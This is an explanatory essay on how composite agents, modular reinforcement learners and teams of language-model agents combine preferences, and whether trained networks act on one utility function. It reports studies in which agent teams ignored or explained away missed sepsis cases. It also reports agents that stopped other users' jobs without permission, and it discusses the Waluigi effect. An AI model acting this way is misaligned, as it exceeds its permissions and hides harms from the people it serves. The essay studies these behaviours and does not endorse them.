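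No agent with fixed weights can match this. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below one third, Bob always gets it. Between those values, they always share it. At exactly one third or two thirds, the agent is indifferent between two of these divisions, but one party still expects no more than 20.

The weights can also shift gradually. Suppose two cakes arrive on successive days and the initial weights are equal. Alice thinks each cake has a 60 percent chance of being red, and Bob thinks each has a 40 percent chance. Both treat the colours of the two cakes as independent.

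| Colours seen so far | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Who gets the latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.60 | 0.40 | Half each |
| Green | 0.40 | 0.60 | Half each |
| Red, red | 0.69 | 0.31 | Alice |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.50 | Half each |
| Green, green | 0.31 | 0.69 | Bob |

Alice needs two correct predictions to win a whole cake. She and Bob have in effect made a bet that each expects to win. Before the first cake arrives, each subagent values its prospects for the second cake at 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 it would get from a guaranteed half.

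The same rule explains why the weights must shift over time to keep a mixture of patient and impatient subagents time-consistent. A subagent with a discount factor of 0.3 plans as if the world had a 30 percent chance of lasting another period. Each time the world does last another period, that counts as a failed prediction, and the rule multiplies the subagent's weight by 0.3.

Whether the resulting agent has one utility function depends on how we describe the outcomes. Critch shows that it behaves like a single agent who is unsure which package is correct, Alice's beliefs and goals or Bob's. The initial weights are its starting probabilities for the two packages, and it updates them as it gets evidence. It therefore maximises expected utility if the outcomes include the colours of the cakes. If an observer records only who gets the cake, the agent's priorities seem to change for no reason.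 Critch suggests that a person who works like this might feel they had found the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

The theorem does not determine the initial weights. A policy that ignores Bob completely is Pareto-optimal, although Bob would never agree to it. The theorem also applies only if Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should treat his opinion as information, and might give up some weight in exchange for it. Each may also have a reason to misreport their beliefs or what they could get without a deal.

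After the observations arrive, one side has lost the bet. Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that contracts of this kind help only if the parties are still willing to honour them then. A separate machine built by the parties can carry out the policy even if the loser no longer likes it, but subagents that remain part of the composite agent have to accept their own loss of influence.

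### Subagents as probability distributions

Critch keeps each subagent's beliefs separate from its goals, but Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent both with a single probability distribution. They adopt an idea from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and then acts to make those predictions come true. Subagent i gives each outcome o a probability Pᵢ(o), and its welfare from that outcome is log Pᵢ(o). Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because developers train most neural networks, including language models, to maximise the log-probability of their training data.

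There are two standard ways to combine such distributions, using weights βᵢ that add up to 1. The linear pool averages the probabilities:

P(o) = Σᵢ βᵢPᵢ(o).

Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ.

The logarithmic pool averages the subagents' log-probabilities, so if log-probability is utility, the pool is a weighted sum of utilities like Harsanyi's. It also gives every subagent a veto, since an outcome that any of them considers impossible gets a probability of zero.

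Linear and logarithmic pooling respond differently to new evidence. Seidenfeld (2012), in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, points out that the linear pool is not "externally Bayesian", meaning that the result can depend on whether a group pools its opinions before or after learning something. Suppose Alice and Bob, who give rain chances of 10 and 90 percent, see clouds that are nine times as likely if rain is coming. If they average their opinions first and then update, they get 90 percent. If they update first, Alice reaches 50 percent and Bob 98.8 percent, an average of 74.4 percent. Equal-weight logarithmic pooling gives 90 percent in either order. Linear pooling would too if the weights shifted by Critch's rule, which would raise Bob's weight to 0.82 because he gave the clouds a higher probability than Alice did.

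Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent gains by joining a pool. A subagent gains if its expected welfare is higher when the pool's distribution produces the outcome than when its own does. With only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different distributions cannot both gain. If subagent i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the subagent's gain is

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

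Since x always lies between the two subagents' probabilities, pooling raises the first outcome's probability for one subagent and lowers it for the other. Suppose they give the first outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives it 0.79. Both subagents prefer the first outcome, so the one that gave it 0.6 gains 0.08 in utility and the one that gave it 0.9 loses 0.25. If one subagent's probability is above a half and the other's is below it, both lose.

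With three or more outcomes, both subagents can gain by pooling logarithmically. In Lee and colleagues' construction, the subagents share a favourite outcome but have different second choices. For example, a painter subagent might give dinner at home a probability of 89.9 percent, painting 10 percent and seeing friends 0.1 percent, while a more sociable subagent gives painting 0.1 percent and seeing friends 10 percent. The table shows the painter's expected welfare with equal weights, and the sociable subagent's results are the mirror image.

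| Source of the outcome | Dinner | Painting | Friends | Painter's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painter alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 |

The logarithmic pool helps both subagents because each nearly vetoes the other's second choice, which leaves dinner as the main option. The linear pool hurts both, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never help one subagent without hurting another. They compare it to a random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn subagent chooses the outcome. The random ballot in Ngo's coalition works the same way, so a rule that encourages honest voting can also prevent the subagents from all gaining at once.

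Logarithmic pooling does not always help either. Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of subagents, no choice of positive weights lets all of them gain from it. A subagent that gains from joining a pool may also contain smaller subagents that lose.

They also prove that any distribution without zero probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents whose beliefs, pooled logarithmically, reproduce it. Such a decomposition is therefore not evidence that a neural network contains those subagents, just as choices that fit a model of several selves are not evidence that a person has them.

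### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the *Waluigi effect*, a reported tendency for language models to become easier to provoke into hostile behaviour after being trained to be helpful. The effect is named after Waluigi, the malicious counterpart of the friendly video game character Luigi. In the model, Luigi is a helpful subagent and a Waluigi is any subagent whose log-probabilities tend to run in the opposite direction to Luigi's.

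Lee and colleagues suppose that training increases Luigi's weight but is allowed to change the pooled distribution only slightly, so other changes in weight must cancel most of Luigi's extra influence. They prove that if the permitted change is small enough, either a Waluigi must gain weight or another subagent that leans the same way as Luigi must lose some.

Suppose Luigi gives a helpful reply 90 percent of the time, Waluigi 10 percent and a neutral subagent 50 percent, and their weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The logarithmic pool is then helpful 60.8 percent of the time. Raising Luigi's weight to 0.4 and Waluigi's to 0.2, while lowering the neutral subagent's to 0.4, leaves this figure unchanged. Raising only Luigi's weight to 0.4, while lowering the neutral subagent's to 0.5, increases it to 65.9 percent.

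The theorem includes a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed subagent and no other subagent loses weight. Waluigi cannot become stronger in that case, because the weights add up to 1 and any weight Luigi gains must come from Waluigi. The general result is still valid. In the example, the extra weight comes from the neutral subagent.

The general result also depends on the limit on how much behaviour can change. Developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change, although they often penalise large departures from the original model. If the limit lets the helpful replies rise to 65.9 percent, Waluigi need not gain anything.

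Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small change in the model, deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Once Waluigi is explicit, training can push directly against it. Both results rely on approximations for small changes. Lee and colleagues present them as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified a Luigi or Waluigi in any particular model.

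### Is a prediction a preference?

All these results treat an outcome's probability as a measure of how much a subagent wants it. This is reasonable for a hungry animal that expects to eat and acts to make that happen, but less so for a forecaster who predicts a 90 percent chance of a storm and hopes to be wrong. Language models are harder to classify because they produce text by sampling from their predictions, so their predictions affect what happens. But a model that continues a transcript of an argument with an insult may only be reproducing how such transcripts usually go. To show that it prefers the insult, researchers would need evidence that it steers towards insults where its training data would not lead it to predict them.

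The training objective does not close this gap. It rewards a model for assigning high probability to text people have already written, whereas the welfare measure scores a subagent by the probability it assigns to outcomes the pool produces. A weather forecaster paid by the first standard should report honest probabilities, while one paid by the second would want the weather itself to become more predictable.

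The second standard can give odd results. By this measure, joining the logarithmic pool raises the painter's welfare, even though it makes painting about nine times less likely. Dinner is the painter's favourite outcome by the same measure, so having dinner every night without a partner would raise its welfare further, to −0.11. Part of the apparent gain from cooperation therefore comes from behaving less randomly, which the painter could do alone.

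Log-probabilities also fix the unit of utility. In ordinary decision theory, doubling an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices, but doubling log-probabilities and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one turns a 90 percent chance into about 99 percent. Lee and colleagues can therefore add up welfare across subagents without choosing a common unit, but only because they assume that the strength of a subagent's preferences matches the confidence of its predictions. Their pooling theorems hold for any set of distributions, but without this assumption the theorems do not show that the subagents have anything to bargain about.

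### Fixed weights or a lasting coalition

Bargaining produces one fixed utility function when the subagents have the same beliefs, know each other's utilities, and can make a binding agreement that covers all their later decisions. Alice and Bob's kitchen plan works this way. If only the subagents' beliefs differ, they should still make one agreement at the start, but it has to specify how each subagent's weight will change with what they observe.

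Enforcement is the hardest condition to meet. Two AI systems might enforce an agreement by jointly building a successor, inspecting its code and handing over all their resources to it. Ngo objects that inspection reveals little if the successor is a neural network whose goals nobody can read. The systems could also change themselves before negotiating. For example, Alice might claim that she gets very angry without cake, then make the claim true so that she can demand a larger share.

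If the parties cannot trust a merged agent, each has a reason to keep some power even if this is wasteful. Ngo gives the example of a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. Their choices may not fit together perfectly, and one partner could in principle coordinate everything while taking the other's wishes into account. Few people would accept this, because nothing would make the partner in charge keep considering the other's wishes. Democracies tolerate inefficient political competition for a similar reason.

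Subagents within one body may have less reason to betray each other than spouses or countries do, since an injury or an early death harms them all. But they cannot make binding agreements. A dieter's subagents for health and for cake can agree on a rule about dessert, but they will have to bargain again if the rule stops being worth keeping.

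## Artificial agents built from explicit modules

An engineer who builds an agent from modules can write the rule that turns the modules' preferences into actions, instead of waiting for agreement to emerge among them. The engineer also knows what the modules are and doesn't have to infer them from the agent's choices.

### Adding up the modules' estimates

Many reinforcement learners choose actions by comparing *Q-values*. An action's Q-value is the total discounted reward the learner expects if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual. A designer who wants a robot to do several things would normally combine them in one reward function. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) instead divides the learner into modules, each of which has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. A central arbitrator adds the modules' Q-values for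 each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

Q-values give the arbitrator more information than recommendations would. Suppose a simulated creature with a food module and a water module stands where three paths meet. The left path leads to 10 units of food, the right path to 10 units of water, and the middle path to 8 units of each. If each module could only recommend the path it values most, the arbitrator would have to choose between left and right. With Q-values, the arbitrator can add up the two modules' values for each path. The totals are 10 for the left path, 10 for the right and 16 for the middle, so it chooses the middle path.

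The sum can mislead, however, if the modules learn separately. Close the middle path, let the creature wait at the junction if it likes, and suppose that rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. A standard method called Q-learning adjusts module j's estimate for an action towards

rⱼ + γ max Qⱼ(s′, a′),

where rⱼ is the module's reward for this step, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation, s′. This is correct for a learner that will choose the next action itself, but a module in a group may be overruled. The food module values waiting at 9, as if the creature were sure to go left afterwards. The water module also values waiting at 9, as if the creature were sure to go right. Waiting therefore scores 18 against 10 for either path, and the creature waits forever.

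Neither module blocks the other, unlike the partners in Grace's parked car, but both estimates are too optimistic. The remedy is a method called Sarsa, which replaces the maximum with the module's estimate for the action that the arbitrator actually takes next:

rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a′).

While the creature keeps waiting, each full revision now cuts the value of waiting by a tenth. After six revisions the total is below 10, and the creature sets off. If it goes left, waiting is worth 9 to the food module and nothing to the water module, so it has no reason to wait at the junction again.

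Sarsa works because each module uses its own reward to estimate the value of the whole agent's behaviour. Since the estimates all concern the same behaviour, they add up to its value under the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent then reaches the best policy for that sum, while running Q-learning separately in each module leads to worse behaviour. Each module may also need to represent only part of the world. For example, a food module can often ignore water.

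The result is a composite agent with one utility function, much like Harsanyi's weighted sum. Whoever scales the modules' rewards sets the weights. The modules must also share a discount factor, or the composite agent will have the same preference reversals as one made of patient and impatient subagents. They can differ in every other way, and the food module still assigns a higher value to the left path however long the creature trains.

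### Aligned rewards without an arbitrator

An arbitrator needs figures from every module before each action, which is impractical for a constellation of satellites or a large communications network. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) describes a system without an arbitrator. Each agent learns to maximise its own reward, and the designer chooses those rewards so that selfish learning serves a single "world utility", G. The rewards are aligned if a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises G.

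A designer might instead require only that any change that benefits every agent also raises G, which resembles the unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a system can meet this requirement and still move quickly to the lowest possible G. The requirement does not cover changes that benefit only one agent, such as a herder in a tragedy of the commons adding another cow at the others' expense.

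Their solution takes its name from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Agent i receives

gᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where z describes what all the agents do and z₋ᵢ is the same description with agent i's part replaced by a fixed default, such as doing nothing. Agent i cannot affect the second term. If it changes its behaviour and the others do not, its own utility and G therefore change by the same amount.

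Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a problem about a crowded bar. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go. In one version, a night with y visitors is worth ye^(−y/6), which is highest when six people come, and G is the sum of these values over all seven nights. There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week.

One natural reward divides each night's value equally among its visitors. An agent gets the largest reward on the emptiest night, so the agents have reason to spread out until each night has 24 visitors and the whole week is worth about 3.1. The best arrangement sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh, which makes the week worth 13.2. An agent rewarded with an equal share would leave the crowded night. With the "wonderful life" reward it stays, because its presence there makes almost no difference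 to that night's value, while joining a six-agent night would lower that night's value by 0.03.

Over 50 runs, agents with the "wonderful life" reward converged to the best possible performance, agents that all received the week's full value did less well, and agents with equal shares did worst. The full-value reward was perfectly aligned with G, but one agent among 168 can hardly detect the effect of its own choice. Subtracting the second term in the "wonderful life" reward removes most of the variation caused by the other agents.

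The subtraction assumes that the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, so it can be wrong when agents influence one another. In another experiment, some agents copied others, and an action that helped the agent that chose it could do harm once others copied it. Wolpert and colleagues regrouped the agents during the run so that those with the most influence on each other shared a reward.

### When conflict is worth keeping

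In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) proved mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best decision-making structure for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. Such conflict can therefore evolve even if natural selection acts only on the whole animal.

A small example shows how a limit on size could have this effect. Suppose an animal should approach a feeding place whenever the value of the food exceeds the danger from predators, and it can distinguish ten levels of each. A brain that stored the right answer for every combination would need 100 entries. A brain with one module that scores food and another that scores danger needs only 20, plus a way to compare the scores. The food module always pushes the animal forward and the danger module always pushes it back, yet the animal makes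 the right choice every time. For both modules to favour the right choice, each would have to be connected to both kinds of information, which would require a larger brain.

This weakens one argument for expecting evolution to remove internal conflict. Selection acts on what an animal does, so if two opposed modules produce the right behaviour with fewer resources than two that agree, selection will preserve the conflict. The proof shows only that such designs are possible, not how often real brains are built this way.

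*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares divided and undivided learners. The simulated creature lives on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It has four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, which start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. Each level rises when the creature finds the matching resource and otherwise falls by 0.004 per step. The creature sees only the squares around it and its own levels, and it has one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

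One version of the creature had a single neural network, rewarded for reducing the creature's overall deviation from the four targets. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for reducing the deviation of one level, and chose actions by adding the networks' Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single network had to begin with a period of random exploration, and it did better as this period approached 10,000 steps. The modular creature matched or beat the best single networks even when it acted at random only 1 percent of the time from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices provide exploration for the others. For example, when the creature goes looking for water, its food module learns about places it would never have chosen to visit.

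Halfway through the creature's life, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, which neither version had encountered before. The modular creature kept its other three levels steady, but the same three levels drifted in the single-network version and did not clearly recover.

The single network's reward formula may explain part of this. It raises each deviation to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. When one level is stuck 15 above its target, correcting a deviation of 1 in another level earns the single network a reward of about 0.002, while a separate module earns a reward of 1 for the same correction. The single network therefore had almost no reward to learn from. Using a plain sum of the four modules' rewards would have made the comparison fairer.

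The modules also learned by ordinary Q-learning, so they could suffer from the false optimism that Russell and Zimdars describe. This probably did little harm in this world, because the creature could always turn around and, with a discount factor of 0.5, a reward four steps away counted for only a sixteenth of its value.

The later journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in a variety of environments. It adds that modular agents coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased, and attributes this partly to more efficient representation. Both studies measured how well the agents met their needs, but neither tested whether their choices between needs were consistent.

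### Teams that share a goal

Developers now build teams of agents that could each do the whole job alone. Each agent is a copy of a language model with its own instructions, tools and conversation history. The agents communicate through messages and shared files, and they usually have not been trained as a team.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the task performance of single agents and four kinds of team. The study covered 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budgets the same. In centralised teams an orchestrator directed the other agents, and in decentralised teams the agents talked to one another as equals. Independent teams combined the results of agents that never communicated, and hybrid teams used both central direction and direct communication between agents.

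Whether centralised or decentralised teams did better depended on the task. Centralised teams improved on a single agent by 80.8 percent in financial analysis, where the work divides easily. Decentralised teams gained 9.2 percent when searching the web. In a planning game where each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Centralised teams amplified errors 4.4 times, compared with 17.2 times for independent teams, because the orchestrator could catch errors before they reached the final answer.

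Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. That cannot hold for all work, since many agents together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) cite in *Worse Together*.

A team of agents can make different trade-offs from one of its members working alone, even when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. They could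 not meet both, because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the safety goal, costs at least $1,445 per patient.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, who could not talk to each other. The manager and coders all ran on the same model. The experimenters tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

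More capable models did not always have larger gaps between the team and the single agent. In a second task the agents built a news recommender, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The Mythos Preview team scored 3 points below the single agent, while the other four models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real records. When agents discovered missed cases, they more often ignored them, explained them away or left them to others. The table combines the results for all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered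 harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, compared with the basic team | Extra cases after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

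These adjusted figures are weaker evidence than they look, because another language model judged the transcripts with access to the number of cases each program had missed. It had to quote evidence for every judgment, but that number may still have influenced its judgments. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

The changes to the teams themselves are better evidence, because the experimenters decided which teams got them. One change made one of the eight coders a safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Another had the manager write a specification, the safety document, before dividing the work. Together, these two changes brought sepsis teams back to single-agent levels on all five models, and they were also the most reliable remedy in the news task. Group chats and reviews by other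 agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either.

Srinivasan and colleagues found something similar when teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. Adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

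This study measured safety. A team that catches fewer cases than a single agent may still be coherent if it consistently gives more weight to cost. To test consistency, researchers could change the price of treatment and see whether one trade-off between money and missed cases predicts all the programs a team writes.

Agents that run on the same model can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents sent requests for resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs. The average was 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same arbitrary number in their instructions and 7.25 when each saw a different number.

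This experiment, too, measured performance. Sol agents requested option A about as often with different numbers (158 times out of 216) as with a common one (160 times), but the different numbers changed how the requests were distributed within each group. Like visitors to Wolpert's bar, these agents needed a reason to choose differently from one another. The different numbers did not help every model, and Haiku agents chose A in every condition.

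### Agents that serve different people

Each agent in *Worse Together* acted for a different user and shared no goal with the other agents. All the users depended on one limited resource. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator agent that served all the users, in 77 scenarios. They measured group performance with scores they defined themselves.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running language models. In a typical scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text the models process), but the budget was 100 million. The agents had to work out from their users' deadlines which jobs mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. A team whose members could message each other achieved 30 percent, and a team that could not communicate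 achieved 7 percent.

Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, two thirds of the agents in teams of four acted, compared with a tenth in teams of sixteen.

Letting agents message each other did not always help. In a fully booked clinic, each agent tried to get an urgent patient seen in time, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases when the agents could message each other and 81 percent when they could not, though all agents could read shared patient notes. Teams often failed for reasons other than missing information. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had all the relevant facts for 80 percent of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time.

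In a third setting, personal assistants placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not yet received it when it checked out.

### Shared objectives, arbitrators and specifications

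The closest thing to a test of consistent goals used a merge queue, where programmers wait to add their changes to a shared program. Four users each wanted a fix included before a deadline, but there was time for only some of the fixes. Paliskara and colleagues checked whether the more valuable of each pair of completed fixes went in first. The coordinator ordered 97 to 100 percent of pairs correctly, while the teams ordered 19 to 49 percent correctly. A random order would get about half right, so the teams as a group showed no preference for the more valuable fixes.

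Giving every agent the release manager's ranking of priorities largely solved this. When a team lead also announced which fix to drop, teams achieved 97 percent of the best possible value, compared with 92 or 93 percent for the coordinator. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead, as did Sonnet 5 teams whose agents also knew to drop the last fix. There were only five runs per scenario, but they suggest that a group of agents can act on one written ranking without an arbitrator.

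Written instructions also worked in the clinic. When every agent had instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator had reached 84.3 percent without those instructions.

Adding a lead to arbitrate helped when a group had to set priorities. It improved the teams that shared a computing budget, even when the lead could only give advice. Leads instructed to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But putting a lead in charge of checkout made little difference for the personal assistants, whose problem was unread messages. Opus 5 teams that had ignored a request honoured it on a second attempt 47 percent of the time with a lead and 46 percent without one. They honoured it 73 percent of the time when the software blocked checkout until the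 agent had read its messages.

A shared objective was not enough. The sepsis coders had one, and so did the bar visitors who all received the week's full value, but in both cases the goal had too little influence on each agent's decisions. The "wonderful life" reward fixed this by isolating the effect of each agent's choice, and the safety lead fixed it by making the whole program one agent's job.

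There is much less evidence that competition produced unity. The food and water modules compete for control of the creature, but the designer decides how to add up their estimates and how much each reward counts. The language-model agents had no chance to replace unsuccessful rivals or to build trust over many rounds of bargaining, so these experiments provide little evidence about what longer competition would do.

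The nearest case comes from the shared computing budget, where agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference may have freed part of the budget for more valuable work, though the runs may also have differed in other ways. The experimenters decided which work was valuable, and the affected users had not agreed to that ranking.

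## Whether a single trained network acts on one set of preferences

A single neural network has no designed boundaries between motives, unlike the creature, with its separate food and water modules, or a team of agents, each with its own instructions. If a language model has competing motives, it acquired them in training, and researchers have to infer them from its behavior.

### Motives tied to contexts

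The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, an account of how such motives form. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A shard is an influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts and grows through reinforcement. Suppose a man tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile activates the reward system in the man's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led him to tell the joke. After many such episodes he has a friendship shard, which affects his choices when he could spend time with friends but has little effect when he is doing his taxes.

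Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, much as Sotala describes brain systems bidding for actions. A baby who turns towards juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so learning should discourage this dithering. But Pope and Turner think most shards are very simple, and compare them to bacteria and thermostats. The overview *Shard Theory* applies the same ideas to artificial systems that learn by reinforcement. Turner later reported evidence that a network trained to solve mazes had several motives that depended on the situation.

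Ngo complained that this account leaves out the most interesting question, which is how a collection of shards could produce an agent that rationally pursues one goal. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap.

### From many values to one

Ngo proposes in *Value systematization* that an agent may come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who values honesty, loyalty and kindness for their own sake might become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about total welfare. She would then have a way to decide what to do when honesty and kindness conflict. But honesty would be only a means to welfare, so she would lie whenever she thought lying would increase it.

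In their bargains, Alice and Bob kept their own utilities and agreed on how to combine them. Here the values themselves change, and an honesty shard may end up with almost no power.

How far the process goes depends on a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, Ngo's term for preserving existing values. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because simple solutions work better on new problems. But training changes a network gradually, and developers want models whose behaviour does not shift suddenly. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data, and so need simplicity more.

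Training can also narrow a system's values. If a system values resources and developers train it in an environment where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money.

One reader of Ngo's essay asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would replace them with a single value W, when it could use W as a shortcut for quick decisions and still check its plans against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the original values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, so keeping them has a disadvantage. Another reader pointed out that people can settle such conflicts by adding exceptions, as chess players do when they make their rules of thumb more detailed with experience. An agent that did this would become more predictable without coming to have one overall goal.

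Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative. The clearest human examples come from moral philosophy, and Ngo notes that people rarely want to systematise their taste in food.

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod argues that intelligent systems are unlikely to maximise one fixed utility function. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but it gave them fear, playfulness, friendship and love, which they value for their own sake. DragonGod expects other search processes, including the training of neural networks, to produce similar collections of context-dependent values. Agents with such values may learn to avoid obvious waste, but they would have no reason to rewrite themselves as utility maximisers.

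Commenters replied that such agents could still build a utility maximiser, even if they never became one. One suggested that a designer could always place a mind inside a loop that scores plans and picks the best. DragonGod doubted that anyone could make such a system competent by design, and described the whole argument as low-confidence speculation. DragonGod also asked for evidence that real systems become more coherent as developers train them longer or make them larger.

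### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They described many pairs of outcomes to a language model and made it choose the one it preferred in each pair. The pairs came from a list of 510 outcomes in 30 categories, including politics, religion, jobs and the AI's own survival.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility and adds random noise every time the outcome appears in a choice. The language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher noisy utility at that moment. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing outcome i over outcome j is

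P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / s),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference in noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If fruit is one s above yoghurt, the model chooses fruit 84 percent of the time, and if it is two s above, 98 percent. The fitting procedure looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' choices were stable when repeated, largely transitive and well described by a utility function. The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Developers had not intended some of these preferences, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above those of others.

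These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model has no preferences and answers at random. But a small model that misunderstands half the descriptions will choose erratically, so a larger one may seem more coherent simply because it understands them, without any change in values.

Later work confirmed that a utility function can fit well when the options are narrow and clearly described. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve language models investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were worse in every respect. All twelve were risk-averse, though to different degrees.

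Buchanan and Foster could measure some of these preferences without repeated sampling, because a language model gives each possible word a score before it produces one. The difference between the scores for "A" and "B" determines the odds of each answer. Irrelevant changes to the menu could alter this difference. Moving an investment to another position could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so these changes affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent.

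### One noisy ranking or several

A Thurstonian model treats inconsistent choices as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise is enough to explain such choices. They asked seven language models with publicly available weights to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two American cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

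The test uses a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose a diner chooses fruit over yoghurt 70 percent of the time and yoghurt over cake 80 percent of the time. If she has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option, fruit must be further above cake than yoghurt is, so she should choose fruit over cake at least 80 percent of the time. If she does so only 60 percent of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all sets of three items, then compared the average with what sampling error alone would produce if the choices came from a single noisy ranking.

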